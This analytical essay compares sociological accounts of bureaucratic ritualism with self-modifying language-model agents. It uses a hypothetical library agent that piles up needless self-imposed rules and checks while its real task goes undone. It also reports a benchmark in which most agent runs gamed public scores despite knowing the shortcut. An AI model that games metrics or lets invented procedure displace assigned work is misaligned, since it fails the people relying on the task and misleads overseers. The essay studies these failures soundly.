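# Ritualism in Self-Modifying AI Agents: Can Process Replace Purpose?

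## What ritualism is, and what it means for an agent to rewrite its own procedures

In sociology, ritualism means following a procedure after it has stopped serving its purpose. Robert K. Merton used the word this way in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), and the stock example is an official who follows every rule without helping anyone. Ritualism is a form of goal displacement, in which people adopt a means to reach a goal and then pursue the means as the goal itself. Some software agents built on language models now write and revise their own instructions, checklists and tools, which raises the question of whether they too can end up maintaining a procedure at the expense of the work.

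Suppose a public library asks an agent to make its catalogue's search page, which now takes four seconds to load, load in under one. The agent works for two hours every night and keeps a file of rules for itself, which it reads at the start of each session. By the sixth night it has cut the load time to 2.6 seconds, but one of its edits has broken the login page, so it writes a sensible rule to run the login tests before and after every edit. On the ninth night the library moves logins to an outside service, and a notice in the project's files records the move. The old tests now check a page that no reader can reach, and they always pass.

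The agent goes on running them. It adds a rule to write up each test result, then a template for the write-ups, then a rule to check each write-up against the template, then a weekly review of the template. By the thirtieth night the file holds 41 rules, and following them takes 95 of the session's 120 minutes. Shrinking the cover images is still on the task list, untried, and the agent never gets to it. The log, which the agent also reads every night, has shown 2.6 seconds since the sixth night.

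### Goals, means and Merton's five responses

A goal, or end, is something a person wants, and a means is a way of getting it. One thing can be both. In an example from the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, someone wants a dog for the company, so the dog is both a goal and a means to company. Philosophers make a similar distinction between two kinds of value. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* defines instrumental value as the value a thing has through its effects on other things, and intrinsic value, also called terminal value, as the value it has for its own sake.

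The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* brings the difference out by asking "why is that good?" again and again until the answers stop. Try it on the login tests. They are good because they catch broken logins, and catching those is good because readers can then reach their accounts while the agent works on speed. The tests have instrumental value only while those links hold, and on the ninth night the first link broke. (A fast search page is presumably not good for its own sake either. But to judge the agent there is no need to follow the chain to its end: the purpose is whatever the people who set the task asked for.)

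Merton wanted to explain why people break social rules without attributing it to biological drives. He began by separating the goals a culture promotes from its norms about acceptable ways to reach them. A culture can come to stress goals more and norms less, or the reverse. Where only winning counts, people use whatever works. His examples include the footballer who secretly slugs the other side's star and the card player who cheats at solitaire. At the other extreme, activities that began as means become ends in themselves, people forget the original purposes, and the group turns against anything new. Merton gave the bureaucrat as an example, and his essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), explains how offices produce such people.

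Merton set out five possible responses for individuals. In the table, a plus means the person accepts the goals or means, a minus means the person drops them, and a plus-minus means the person rejects them and substitutes new ones. The last column is an illustration from the library case and is not part of his work.

| Response | Goals | Approved means | What the library's agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
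| Conformity | + | + | Work on the load time by permitted steps |
| Innovation | + | − | Speed the page up by switching off security checks it has orders to leave on |
| Ritualism | − | + | Keep up the tests and write-ups while the load time stands still |
| Retreatism | − | − | Stop working on the page and stop following the rules |
| Rebellion | ± | ± | Set itself a different project with different rules |

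Merton's 1938 article gives ritualism only a few lines. Most of it concerns innovation, which he used to explain crime. In his account of ritualism, a person who cannot reach the goal, but has absorbed the norms very thoroughly, gives up the goal and keeps conforming. *Anomie and Strain* (Featherstone and Deflem, 2003) describes the article as a twelve-page outline that Merton revised and extended for decades. It summarizes the ritualist's goals as "out of reach or abandoned". Those are different situations, and an outsider would have trouble telling which one applied to an agent, or whether either did.

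Two remarks in the article apply to agents better than the typology itself. The first is that the five categories describe what people do in particular situations, not types of personality. The library's agent could be ritualistic about login tests and effective at fixing broken links. The second, in a footnote, is that a ritual may come with a mythology that makes it look like it is still a means to an end, and Merton wrote that ritual has gone furthest when nobody asks for the justification. A language model will supply a fluent reason for almost any rule, so a plausible sentence beside rule 23 is weak evidence that the rule does anything.

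### What an agent is, and which parts of it can change

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. To turn it into an agent, engineers surround it with a scaffold (many papers say "harness"): everything around the model that lets it act, including prompts, tools, memory files, checks and control code. The survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, writes the agent at time t as a pair:

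A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)), with Σ(t) = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g. The agent's behavior depends on both, so a change to Σ can alter that behavior considerably while θ stays the same.

The agent's model reasons, calls a tool (to run a test, for example), reads the result and repeats, in a short loop that the software engineer Addy Osmani describes in *Agent Harness Engineering*. Long jobs need a second loop around that one. In Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, the agent runs its checks, appends what happened to a progress file, updates the task list and starts again, reading what it needs from disk. One file holds the plan, another the notes, and a third a running set of rules. Files like these store whatever the agent has "learned" over many nights of work.

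An agent with permission to write to its own files can rewrite most of the scaffold:

- the prompts, meaning standing instructions such as the library agent's 41 rules;
- memory notes about earlier sessions;
- skills, which are routines it has stored for reuse;
- code, including its tools and the logic that decides what runs when;
- the checks that determine whether a piece of work counts as finished.

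Together these determine the workflow, the sequence of steps that the scaffold prescribes for a task. Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on the task, such as a routine for compressing images, from skills that act on the agent itself, such as a routine for writing new tools or reorganising a prompt. The library agent's weekly template review is the second kind, because it acts only on another procedure.

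Not every change of plan is self-modification. An agent revises its intentions constantly while it works, and most of that disappears when the task ends. Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for changes that last, and for changes to the scaffold they write:

Σ(t+1) = U(Σ(1), …, Σ(t), E), with θ(t+1) = θ(t)

E is any signal the agent produces by running, and U is the mechanism that commits a change based on that signal. The agent proposes a change, runs, evaluates the result, and keeps or discards the change. A self-modifying agent is one that can make changes to its own scaffold that last into later runs, usually with its weights fixed.

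The definition is loose about what counts as E. It can be a test result, the agent's own critique of its last session, or just a proposed edit, so "That nearly went wrong, so add a rule" counts. Some systems are much stricter and use outcome selection, which means they keep a change only if the changed agent does better on scored tasks. Earlier designs also varied widely. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, adopts a change only on proof that it will raise expected future reward, whereas EURISKO, a program of the 1980s, relied on its user to prune unproductive heuristics by hand. The library's agent keeps the rules it proposes without a proof or a scored comparison.

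### Goodhart's law and metric gaming

Scoring brings a different problem. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* credits the familiar wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest is a loose fit between measure and goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. A more harmful one appears when hard optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization may stay useful, become useless, or set the goal back, depending on the size of the measure's rare, extreme errors.

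Metric gaming is raising a measured score without doing the thing the score was meant to measure. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with seven agents and three data-modelling tasks, each with an optional shortcut that inflates the public score and fails on hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up much of the answer it was supposed to predict. The agents worked in a loop of editing, scoring and logging. Averaged over two judge models, 57.1% of runs counted as cheating. Among runs that both judges classed as cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

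Gaming a metric differs from ritualism, although both lose the purpose. An agent that games a metric will drop any procedure that fails to raise its score, whereas a ritualistic agent keeps the procedure even when the score doesn't improve. The two overlap only when the score measures whether procedures were followed, for example if the library graded its agent on completed checklists. Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about a similar case, audit in British universities. She argued that these procedures for evaluating performance had started to endanger the work being evaluated.

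### A test for ritualism

An agent's conduct counts as ritualism here if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone gave the agent a purpose.
2. The agent adopted a procedure to serve that purpose.
3. The agent kept or elaborated the procedure after it had stopped helping.
4. The purpose suffered, and signs of this were available to the agent.

Ritualism requires the agent to have adopted the procedure itself, which rules out many useless instructions. Prasad and colleagues told some agents to judge the validity of every experiment as they logged it, with a label and a short justification. Agents with this instruction cheated in 40 of 71 runs, and agents without it cheated in 35 of 63, or about 56% in both cases. Samples this small could hide a modest effect, but on these figures the instruction was an excess rule, meaning a written instruction whose removal would not make results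 worse. The researchers imposed it, however, so following it was not ritualism.

It is hard to establish whether a procedure has stopped helping. A smoke alarm that has been silent for ten years may still be worth keeping, and a test that always passes may be guarding against a rare disaster. Finding out requires removing the rule and comparing results over enough runs for the rare disaster to have a chance of happening. The condition about signs separates ritualism from ignorance. If nothing in the agent's files or test results showed that the world had changed, the agent had a good reason to follow the rule even though the rule was bad.

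The test measures only what the agent does, not what it feels or values. "Pursuing the means as the goal" sounds like a claim about motives, but Merton's categories describe conduct, and he warns in a footnote against taking the ritualist's reasons at face value. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly treats the gap between a proxy and true quality as a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. In the cheating runs in BaitBench, agents often named the shortcut and took it anyway, which suggests that an agent's stated awareness is a poor guide to what it will do. However, a behavioural test can't distinguish an agent that has somehow come to value its checklist from one that carries old text forward because nothing prompts it to delete any, though the two would probably need different repairs.

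The library's agent easily meets the first two conditions. Its purpose was a load time under one second, and it adopted the login tests to pursue that purpose without locking readers out. The tests stopped helping on the ninth night, but the agent kept running them for three more weeks. The write-ups, the template and the review are the elaboration. They never sped anything up, and from the ninth night on they documented tests of a dead page. The signs were the notice about logins and a log with the same number on every line, both in files the agent could read.

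Judging whether the checklist hurt the purpose takes more care, because the load time stalled on the sixth night, three nights before the tests became useless. The checklist can't have caused the stall, but it may have prolonged it by using up the time in which the agent would have shrunk the cover images. The library could check by deleting the login tests and everything that grew out of them, then letting the agent work for a week. If the page gets faster, the case is ritualism. If it stays at 2.6 seconds with the images shrunk and the whole two hours free, the deleted rules were merely excess rules, which used some computing time but didn't keep the page from getting faster.

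## How sociologists explain rules that become ends, and what they found

Merton's 1938 typology included the ritualist but hardly explained how people become ritualists. He offered an explanation in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", and later sociologists have mostly extended or disputed it. Some of their rival explanations don't assume that people feel any attachment to rules.

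Offices complicate the four-part test a little. It asks whether an agent kept up a procedure that it had adopted itself, and a clerk who applies a statute did not write the statute, so a test of single clerks would almost never find ritualism. For offices, then, the agent is the organisation, and the clerks, managers and rulebooks are its parts. (This is less of a dodge than it sounds. The people who could repeal a useless rule usually work somewhere in the same organisation.)

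### Merton's argument from discipline

Merton started from Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy set the terms for everyone after him. Weber described an "ideal type", a pure form that real offices only approximate. It has fixed duties, a hierarchy, appointment by examination, and general rules that spare superiors from issuing a fresh order for every case. Weber dwelt on what such an office achieves, above all precision and reliability. Merton asked what the same features cost, and Merton sums up his answer in four steps:

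1. An effective bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it demands strict devotion to its regulations.
2. Devotion turns the regulations into absolutes, and officials stop seeing them as relative to a purpose.
3. Absolute rules get in the way when special conditions arise that the people who drew up the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The very things that make the organisation efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular instances.

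Merton's argument depends mostly on the move from the first step to the second, which requires explaining why devotion overshoots. He attributes this to a margin of safety. Just as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load, an organisation instils a stronger attachment to duty than the work strictly requires. The surplus attachment then shifts from the organisation's aims to the details of conduct that the rules prescribe. The extreme case is an official whom Merton calls the bureaucratic virtuoso, who never forgets a single rule and therefore cannot help many of his clients.

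His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927. The law required five years of continuous residence, and the Department of Labor ruled that he had broken it by going to Antarctica with Byrd. He had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition and stayed at a base called Little America, in a region that Americans had explored and occupied. The naturalisation bureau answered that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would mean ruling on international questions outside its authority.

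This is a weaker example of ritualism than it looks. The residence rule presumably existed to ensure that new citizens had real ties to the country, and nothing suggests that it had stopped doing so for ordinary applicants, though it failed for one unusual man. The bureau also had a point, since a naturalisation office that decides for itself who owns parts of Antarctica could do a different kind of harm. Merton's third step is about exceptions to a rule that otherwise works, whereas the login tests in the library example no longer have any reason to exist. His essay does not show that the same devotion would keep both kinds of rule in place.

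Merton's second idea, "trained incapacity", fits the lost reason better. He took the term from the economist Thorstein Veblen, and it means that a person's abilities act as blind spots. Training that worked in the past produces the wrong response when conditions change and the person doesn't recognise it. Merton borrowed an illustration from the critic Kenneth Burke, in which a farmer teaches chickens that a bell means food and later rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter. The chickens need not be fond of the bell to respond to it; they only need to be well trained. They also have no way of finding out what has changed, so under the four-part test they are ignorant rather than ritualistic. An official who had a memo describing the new circumstances would have a way of finding out.

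Merton explained officials' devotion to the rules by how their careers are organized. Incremental pay rises, promotion by seniority, and pensions reward conformity, and officials who plan their lives around them become timid and over-concerned with the regulations. Because promotion goes by seniority, colleagues don't compete for it, so they come to feel that they share a fate and defend their position together. Merton cites a report by A. Lawrence Lowell, a president of Harvard, on how permanent staff dealt with newly elected superiors who offended them. They withheld information until the superior made mistakes, or brought him more documents than he could sign, let alone read.

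Merton thought self-interest was only part of the explanation, and that pride of craft might matter more. Officials identify with their way of working and resist changes that others impose. He noticed the same pride in pickpockets, who delight in the difficult, risky feat of emptying a left front trouser pocket. In time, a rule introduced for technical reasons acquires a moral standing of its own. Merton pointed out that the psychologist Gordon Allport had studied this process in individuals, as the "functional autonomy" of motives. Merton said his own essay added the constraints an organisation places on people.

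If Merton's argument is right, officials with secure jobs on a graded career ladder should be the rigid ones. He did not test this. His evidence is a newspaper report, some political history and the complaints of unemployed men at the Greenwich Employment Exchange, who found the clerks haughty. He adds in a footnote that the researcher who recorded those complaints also watched the clerks and found them hurried, with little sign of harshness. Merton ends the essay by calling for data, including on whether bureaucracies select especially submissive or domineering people and whether holding office makes people more domineering.

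Merton's account also leaves two questions unanswered, as the French sociologist Michel Crozier observed in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* (1964). Crozier reads Merton as implying a circle, in which rigid conduct creates trouble with the public, and the trouble creates demand for more control. He then asks why people would stick to a method that fails, and why, if each failure brings more control, the organisation doesn't get steadily worse until it stops working.

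### Organisations and departments that acquire their own aims

Robert Michels had described displacement on a larger scale in *Political Parties* (1911), which draws mainly on the German Social Democratic Party. He asked why socialist parties, which preached democracy, came under the control of a few leaders. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that democratic action on any scale needs a bureaucratic organisation, which then destroys democracy. Bureaucracy also undermines the party's aims. A mass party needs paid officials, newspapers and a treasury. The officials depend on the party for their income, and a serious attempt at revolution would give the state an excuse to crush it. So the leaders grow cautious, and preserving the party, which began as a means to socialism, becomes the goal of their policy.

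Michels describes goal displacement without ritualism. His account doesn't require anyone to keep following a procedure, and a party might drop any number of its procedures to survive. The leaders could also reasonably argue that the party could not bring about socialism if the police dissolved it. An outsider would have needed to see them pass up a safe chance to advance socialism before concluding that survival had replaced it as their goal.

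Philip Selznick looked for the problem within an organisation's departments. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams, generated electricity and promoted better farming, and was then widely admired as a model of democratic administration. Such an agency delegates technical decisions to specialists for good reason. As Crozier summarises the argument, the specialists then become narrower in outlook and more conscious of themselves as a caste, and outside interests with the same aims support them. The resulting difficulties seem to call for more specialisation, and the process repeats.

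In the TVA, the agricultural staff worked through the state agricultural colleges and came to side with them inside the agency. For instance, they opposed buying extra land around the reservoirs that other departments wanted for public use. Selznick also offered an explanation for why such organisations don't fall apart. The TVA gave its opponents seats in its decision-making, which he called co-optation, and spread an ideology that kept staff at every level loyal enough. But co-optation also let the farm interests into the agency.

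The TVA had several purposes, and whether its purpose suffered depends on which one is meant. A department that pursues better farming at the expense of public land is still doing part of the agency's job, so it is hard to tell whether Selznick's case meets the fourth condition of the test. His contribution was to observe that displacement can happen while every specialist works competently towards a sensible goal.

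### Rules in place of supervision: the gypsum plant

In 1948 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained that his colleagues had one stock explanation for red tape, that officials value their routines too much, and applied it without looking closely at any red tape. He was already studying a gypsum plant in upstate New York. Chriss (2001), in *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University*, describes a plant where generations of the same local families worked under lenient managers, who overlooked lateness and might look away while a worker "borrowed" a tool. Gouldner called this leniency the indulgency pattern.

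In 1948 the old manager died, and his successor, whom Gouldner calls Vincent Peele, set out to run the plant strictly by the rules. Peele enforced the chain of command, formalised job descriptions and required more reports from his managers. He restricted moves between jobs and closed off the sample room, where injured workers had recuperated. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) Gouldner explained the new rules by what they did for relations between bosses and workers.

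In Gouldner's explanation, workers with little motivation need watching, and close watching causes resentment. An impersonal rule eases the resentment because a foreman can point to it instead of giving a personal order. But the rule also shows workers how little they can do and still be in the right, so their motivation stays low and the plant ends up with both the rules and the supervision. The rules survive because they help keep the peace, which is not their official purpose. Of all the mechanisms here, this one depends least on anyone mistaking a means for an end.

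Gouldner also separated kinds of rule that Merton had lumped together:

- The no-smoking rule was a dead letter. Insurers had put up the signs, everyone smoked beneath them, and workers stopped only when management warned that a fire inspector was coming.
- The safety rules were the most elaborate in the plant, with an official report for every use of first aid, and workers broadly supported them. At times it was the workers who pressed for more, for example by trying to write safety duties into the union contract.
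- The rule against absenteeism rested on punishment, and the miners underground successfully resisted it.

So the volume of paperwork is a poor sign of ritualism. The safety rules generated plenty of it and apparently worked, while the no-smoking signs were useless for their stated purpose but burdened nobody, which makes them an excess rule at most. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) keeps Gouldner's distinction, separating written rules that help employees do their work from rules meant to extract effort and compliance. Adler and Borys expect employees to have very different attitudes towards the two, which could explain why earlier research on how employees feel about written rules produced contradictory results.

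The sociologist Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, reread Gouldner's books and found a detail that Gouldner had passed over. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, but only the last change threatened the indulgency pattern, so a new manager is not enough to produce a surge of rules. Burawoy points to two other causes in Gouldner's own material. The company had begun installing $1.5 million worth of new machinery before the old manager died, and competition had stiffened after the war while unemployment weakened the workers' bargaining position. Because all of this happened at once in a single plant, nobody can tell the causes apart.

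Burawoy gives Gouldner more credit for his account of the miners. Gouldner concluded from their resistance that rules provoke a countermovement. He used this against Michels, arguing that oligarchy can keep destroying democracy only if people keep rebuilding it. The workers at the plant provided a partial example when they went on a wildcat strike. By then, the researchers had done two years of fieldwork and another manager had replaced Peele. If the tightened regime was failing to win the workers' effort, the strike was a clear sign of it to management.

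### Crozier's circle, in which rules breed rules

Crozier based his explanation on two French public bodies, which he calls the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. In both, impersonal rules governed almost everything. The Agency's rules specified each routine operation and the order of the steps. Staff moved up a category by competitive examination, and seniority determined nearly everything within a category. The Monopoly had six categories, and for many years hardly anyone had moved between them.

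These rules had a purpose that the staff valued, which was to protect them from favouritism. A boss who can neither reward nor punish has little hold over anyone. The protection has consequences, though, and they feed on each other:

1. Rules never cover every case, so somebody must decide the rest. If the nearest supervisor decides, favouritism returns, so the decisions move up to people whom the staff cannot pressure and who have no first-hand knowledge of the problem.
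2. Each grade of staff loses contact with the grades above and below. Only the peer group now stands between a person and the organisation, and it punishes members who step out of line.
3. Whatever the rules fail to settle becomes a source of power. In the Monopoly this was the breakdown of machines, which gave the maintenance workers a hold over everyone else.
4. Staff resent both the remote decisions and the pockets of power, and the only remedy that gives no individual power over them is a further round of rules and centralisation.

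When a rule handles a case badly, the failure creates pressure to make the rule more detailed and binding rather than to drop it. Crozier defines a bureaucratic organisation as one "that cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". The loop of error, information and correction is broken, partly because the people who see the errors cannot change the programme.

Crozier also explains why staff put up with ritualism. He sees them as strategists who often benefit from it. A group that treats its own small task as an end can claim that the whole organisation depends on it and use that claim to bargain. Employees whose prospects depend on the group gain by joining in, while those who must impress other departments would lose by it. Crozier applies the same reasoning to the old-fashioned clerk, who followed instructions to the letter partly because of trained incapacity, but also for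 protection, because mistakes were harshly punished.

French civil servants had a form of strike, the *grève du zèle*, in which they brought an office to a halt by obeying every rule exactly. People who do this on purpose know that following the rules is not enough to keep the office running. This is a problem for any test of ritualism based on conduct, because an observer who arrived during the strike would mistake the strikers for ritualists.

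Crozier disagrees with Merton about where to look for ritualism. He argues that rules alone don't produce it, since many large private firms have impersonal tasks and petty regulations but little ritualism. In his view, it also requires the isolation of each grade and pressure from the peer group. He expects rigidity when a setting is wholly predictable, because managers can prescribe everything in advance, and when it is wholly unpredictable, because trying to adapt seems pointless. He also thinks goal displacement was more common in older organisations that demanded lifelong commitment, such as the Prussian army. His evidence comes from two French public-sector bodies, and he concedes that the French setting limits his model.

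### Procedures for show, and procedures nobody revisits

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations doing quite different work have similar procedures because outsiders expect them. An organisation that adopts the expected planning office or personnel test gains trust and money. Meyer and Rowan called such expectations myths. Encyclopedia.pub says they defined these myths as the prevailing practices and procedures that organisations adopt to maintain legitimacy, stability and resources. One of their examples is a bus company that must serve its required routes even when few passengers ride.

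A procedure adopted for show may get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means they keep the procedure on display, let staff do the job in their own way, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. The gypsum plant's no-smoking signs fit this description well, as does the warning before each inspection.

Decoupling makes this mechanism a doubtful source of ritualism as the four-part test defines it. If the organisation adopted a procedure to satisfy outsiders, it never adopted it to serve the work, and the procedure still helps as long as the outsiders stay satisfied. The procedure may also interfere little with the work, because decoupling exists to limit that interference. The mechanism is more likely to produce excess rules. Ritualism would arise when decoupling breaks down and staff have to actually follow procedures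 that the organisation adopted for appearances.

The 1977 paper is theoretical and contains no data of its own. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker provided some in a 1983 study of when American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Where the state did not impose the reform, a city's characteristics helped to predict early adoption. Later, they no longer predicted adoption, as people came to expect a well-run city to have the reform. This supports the claim about why organisations adopt procedures, but provides little evidence on whether they keep useless ones.

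*The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou, follows individual rules through time. They used the archives of Stanford University, whose written rules go back to the 1890s, and recorded when each rule appeared, when the university revised it and when it lapsed. They treated a rule as the written solution to an old problem, which stays in force until a new problem draws attention to it. A rule can therefore outlive its reason even if nobody is devoted to it, because attention is scarce and a useless rule that causes no complaint attracts none.

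One of their results bears directly on Crozier's argument. If rules lead to more rules, an organization that already has many should add new ones faster. Stanford's rulebook kept growing, but more slowly as rules accumulated, presumably because the old rules already covered more of the problems that arose. This is only one university, and Crozier could reply that a university is a poor example of his closed bureaucratic system. Still, it is the only evidence among these studies that comes from counting rules over decades, and it weighs against runaway growth.

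### What surveys and performance figures found

Merton's claim about personality is the easiest to test with a survey, and the survey evidence has gone against it. Melvin Kohn's *Bureaucratic Man* (1971) used interviews with a representative sample of 3,101 American men in civilian jobs. Kohn measured how bureaucratic each man's employer was by its number of levels of supervision, then compared the men's values and their performance on tests of intellectual flexibility. Men in more bureaucratic organisations were slightly but consistently more flexible and more open to new experience, and they valued self-direction slightly more. Some of the difference arose because bureaucracies hire better-educated people, but Kohn attributed more of it to working conditions, chiefly greater job protection, along with somewhat higher pay and more complex work.

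Merton expected tenure and a graded career to make officials timid, but in Kohn's data men with more job protection tended to think more flexibly. A defender of Merton could answer that Kohn measured what men were like, not how they handled rules at work. That is a fair reply, and Crozier's strategists support it, since they show that an intelligent, flexible person may follow a bad rule because the organisation makes it the safe thing to do. But this defence gives up Merton's claim that bureaucracy shapes officials' personalities, and explains their behaviour only by the situation they are in.

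Later researchers in public administration made the same contrast explicit. In *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, Bozeman and Rainey (1998) compared the theory that certain officials prefer elaborate rules with the rival possibility that some organisations need more of them. In *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, DeHart-Davis (2007) cites their work among several studies which suggest that there are few rule-bound officials in public or private organisations. She surveyed employees in four Midwestern cities by post about their willingness to bend rules. Willingness was higher among risk-takers and nonconformists, and in workplaces with more red tape and more centralised decisions. It was lower in workplaces that relied more on written rules. That last result is roughly what Merton would expect, but a one-time survey cannot show whether written rules make people careful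 or careful people end up in workplaces with many written rules.

Peter Blau, another of Merton's students at Columbia, observed interviewers in a state employment agency for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Their job was to match applicants with vacancies. The agency at first counted how many interviews each person held, and interviewers responded by holding many interviews and spending little time on clients who were hard to place. After management added other counts, including referrals and placements, some interviewers began hiding vacancy notices from their colleagues so they could fill the jobs themselves.

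Blau compared two sections of the agency, which had a dozen interviewers in total. In one, the interviewers competed for vacancies, and those who hoarded the most made more placements than their colleagues. The other section shared its vacancies and as a group filled roughly two-thirds of them, compared with about three-fifths in the competitive section. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. Blau attributed it to the cooperative section's more secure jobs and to its supervisor, who relied less on the statistics. From this agency and a second one, he concluded that officials cling to procedure when they feel insecure among their colleagues and superiors, and that secure officials often welcome change. This is again the opposite of what Merton predicted, and it agrees with Kohn.

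The interviewers responded to the figures with metric gaming rather than ritualism, since they changed how they worked as soon as the count changed. The best-known quantitative study with "goal displacement" in its title also describes metric gaming. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, examined school districts in Texas, which the state judged by the share of pupils who passed standardised exams. Districts could raise their pass rates by liberally exempting certain pupils. Bohte and Meier found that this cheating was associated with scarce resources and heavy demands on a district. They trace the incentive to the difficulty of measuring an agency's contribution to society. Overseers count outputs instead, and staff then maximise those outputs whether or not that serves the goal. Schools under strain could raise their pass rates without keeping up any useless routine, so their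 behaviour was not ritualism.

Statistical work supports the claim that performance measures displace goals, and it supports Meyer and Rowan's explanation of why procedures spread. It also supports the view that written rules persist as solutions to old problems, although only at one university. The other explanations rest on close study of one or two organisations each, and those studies are not fully independent of one another. Selznick, Gouldner and Blau had all studied with Merton, and Chriss recounts that Merton counted their studies among the most important on bureaucracy by members of his circle. They began their fieldwork knowing what he expected them to find, which makes it more impressive that Gouldner and Blau reached different explanations.

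None of these studies cleanly meets all four conditions of the test. In particular, none of them compared an organisation's results before and after it dropped a procedure.

### The conditions each mechanism needs

The mechanisms differ in the conditions they need, and five conditions recur. The first is careers, meaning prospects of pay, promotion or continued livelihood that depend on conduct. The second is sanctions, which are penalties ranging from a reprimand to the suppression of a party. The third is an audience, an outside group whose approval the organisation needs. The fourth is lost reasons, when the people who follow a rule no longer connect it with its purpose or haven't noticed that circumstances have changed. The fifth is remote results, which arrive late, are hard to measure, or are out of sight of whoever controls the rules.

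In the table, "yes" marks a condition the argument requires, and "helps" marks one that strengthens it. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since the sociologists did not list their conditions this way. Only trained incapacity and the unrevisited rule do not require someone who stands to gain or lose by the procedure.

| Mechanism | Careers | Sanctions | Audience | Lost reasons | Remote results | Evidence |
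|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devotion to rules (Merton) | Yes | Helps | No | Yes | Helps | Anecdotes; surveys mostly against |
| Trained incapacity (Merton, after Veblen) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Anecdotes |
| Survival of the organisation (Michels) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Case study of socialist parties |
| Goals of departments (Selznick) | Helps | No | Yes | No | Helps | Case study of one agency |
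| Rules in place of supervision (Gouldner) | Helps | Yes | No | No | No | Case study of one plant |
| Rules that breed rules (Crozier) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Two case studies; Stanford's rule counts against |
| Procedures for legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | No | Helps | Yes | No | Yes | Statistics on adoption, not on persistence |
| Rules nobody revisits (March, Schulz and Zhou) | No | No | No | Yes | Helps | Rule histories from one university |
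| Scored outputs (Blau; Bohte and Meier) | Helps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Observation and statistics, mostly of metric gaming |

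## The view that agents can displace goals as bureaucracies do

Trained incapacity and the unrevisited rule can occur even when nobody has a stake in the procedure, so they are the natural start for an argument that software agents can displace goals as bureaucracies do. At its strongest, the argument is that displacement can happen without anyone loving a rule, as long as compliance is easier to see than results, something reinforces compliance, and the reason for the rule has been forgotten. An agent can check in a second whether it has filled in a template, but it may never learn whether the template helped. Its training probably rewarded orderly work. It also wrote its rules in earlier sessions that it can't remember, so it now reads them as instructions. On this view, an agent could behave like Merton's official without any ambition, fear or pride.

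### The iSRL draft on goal inversion

*When the Means Become the End* (Lalitha A R, 2026) makes the comparison with Merton directly. It is an April 2026 draft from the research group iSRL and reports no results. Its second author is Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the authorship note, Lalitha A R noticed the problem, and Claude proposed the main hypothesis, designed the experiment and wrote the text.

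A researcher asked a model to record in a lab log why a certain paper mattered. The model wrote four sections with headers, accurate claims, proper citations and a note on limitations, but it didn't state the one useful idea clearly enough for someone reading the log six months later.

Lalitha A R calls this instrumental-terminal goal inversion. Let G_T be the goal of the task, and let C = {c₁, …, cₙ} be the constraints that should serve it, such as section headings or a word limit. Inversion occurs when an output satisfies C but fails G_T because the model treated satisfying C as enough to finish the task. The definition has five conditions:

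1. The prompt states G_T.
2. The prompt spells out C.
3. The output satisfies all or most of C.
4. A reader who has only the output cannot do what G_T required.
5. Factual error, hallucination or a misread task does not explain the failure.

The first condition separates inversion from specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a badly stated objective. The standard example is a boat-racing program that circled for points and never finished the race. The distinction between inversion and goal misgeneralization is less clear. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, then pursues it when circumstances change. Lalitha A R argues that circumstances had not changed, because a log entry is an ordinary request. But none of the five conditions requires this, and a model that had learned to produce complete-looking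 documents would have written the same log entry.

The draft's main hypothesis is that inversion becomes more likely as constraints grow in number and detail, even if the goal is stated just as clearly. The proposed reason is that a model can satisfy constraints locally, one heading at a time, but has to serve the purpose across the whole response. Lalitha A R expects the reverse for people, because a template frees them to think about content. The evidence for this claim about people is research on how often they fail to carry out their intentions, not on how they work with templates. The claim is also in tension with Merton's account of officials whom dense rules had led away from their purpose. One possible reply is that officials have careers to protect, and that a template does no harm to someone with nothing at stake.

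In the proposed experiment, models and people would do the same tasks under three conditions. One task is to summarise a paper so that a reader can decide whether to read it.

- Condition A states only the goal.
- Condition B adds suggested sections and a rough length.
- Condition C adds required headers, word limits and mandatory elements.

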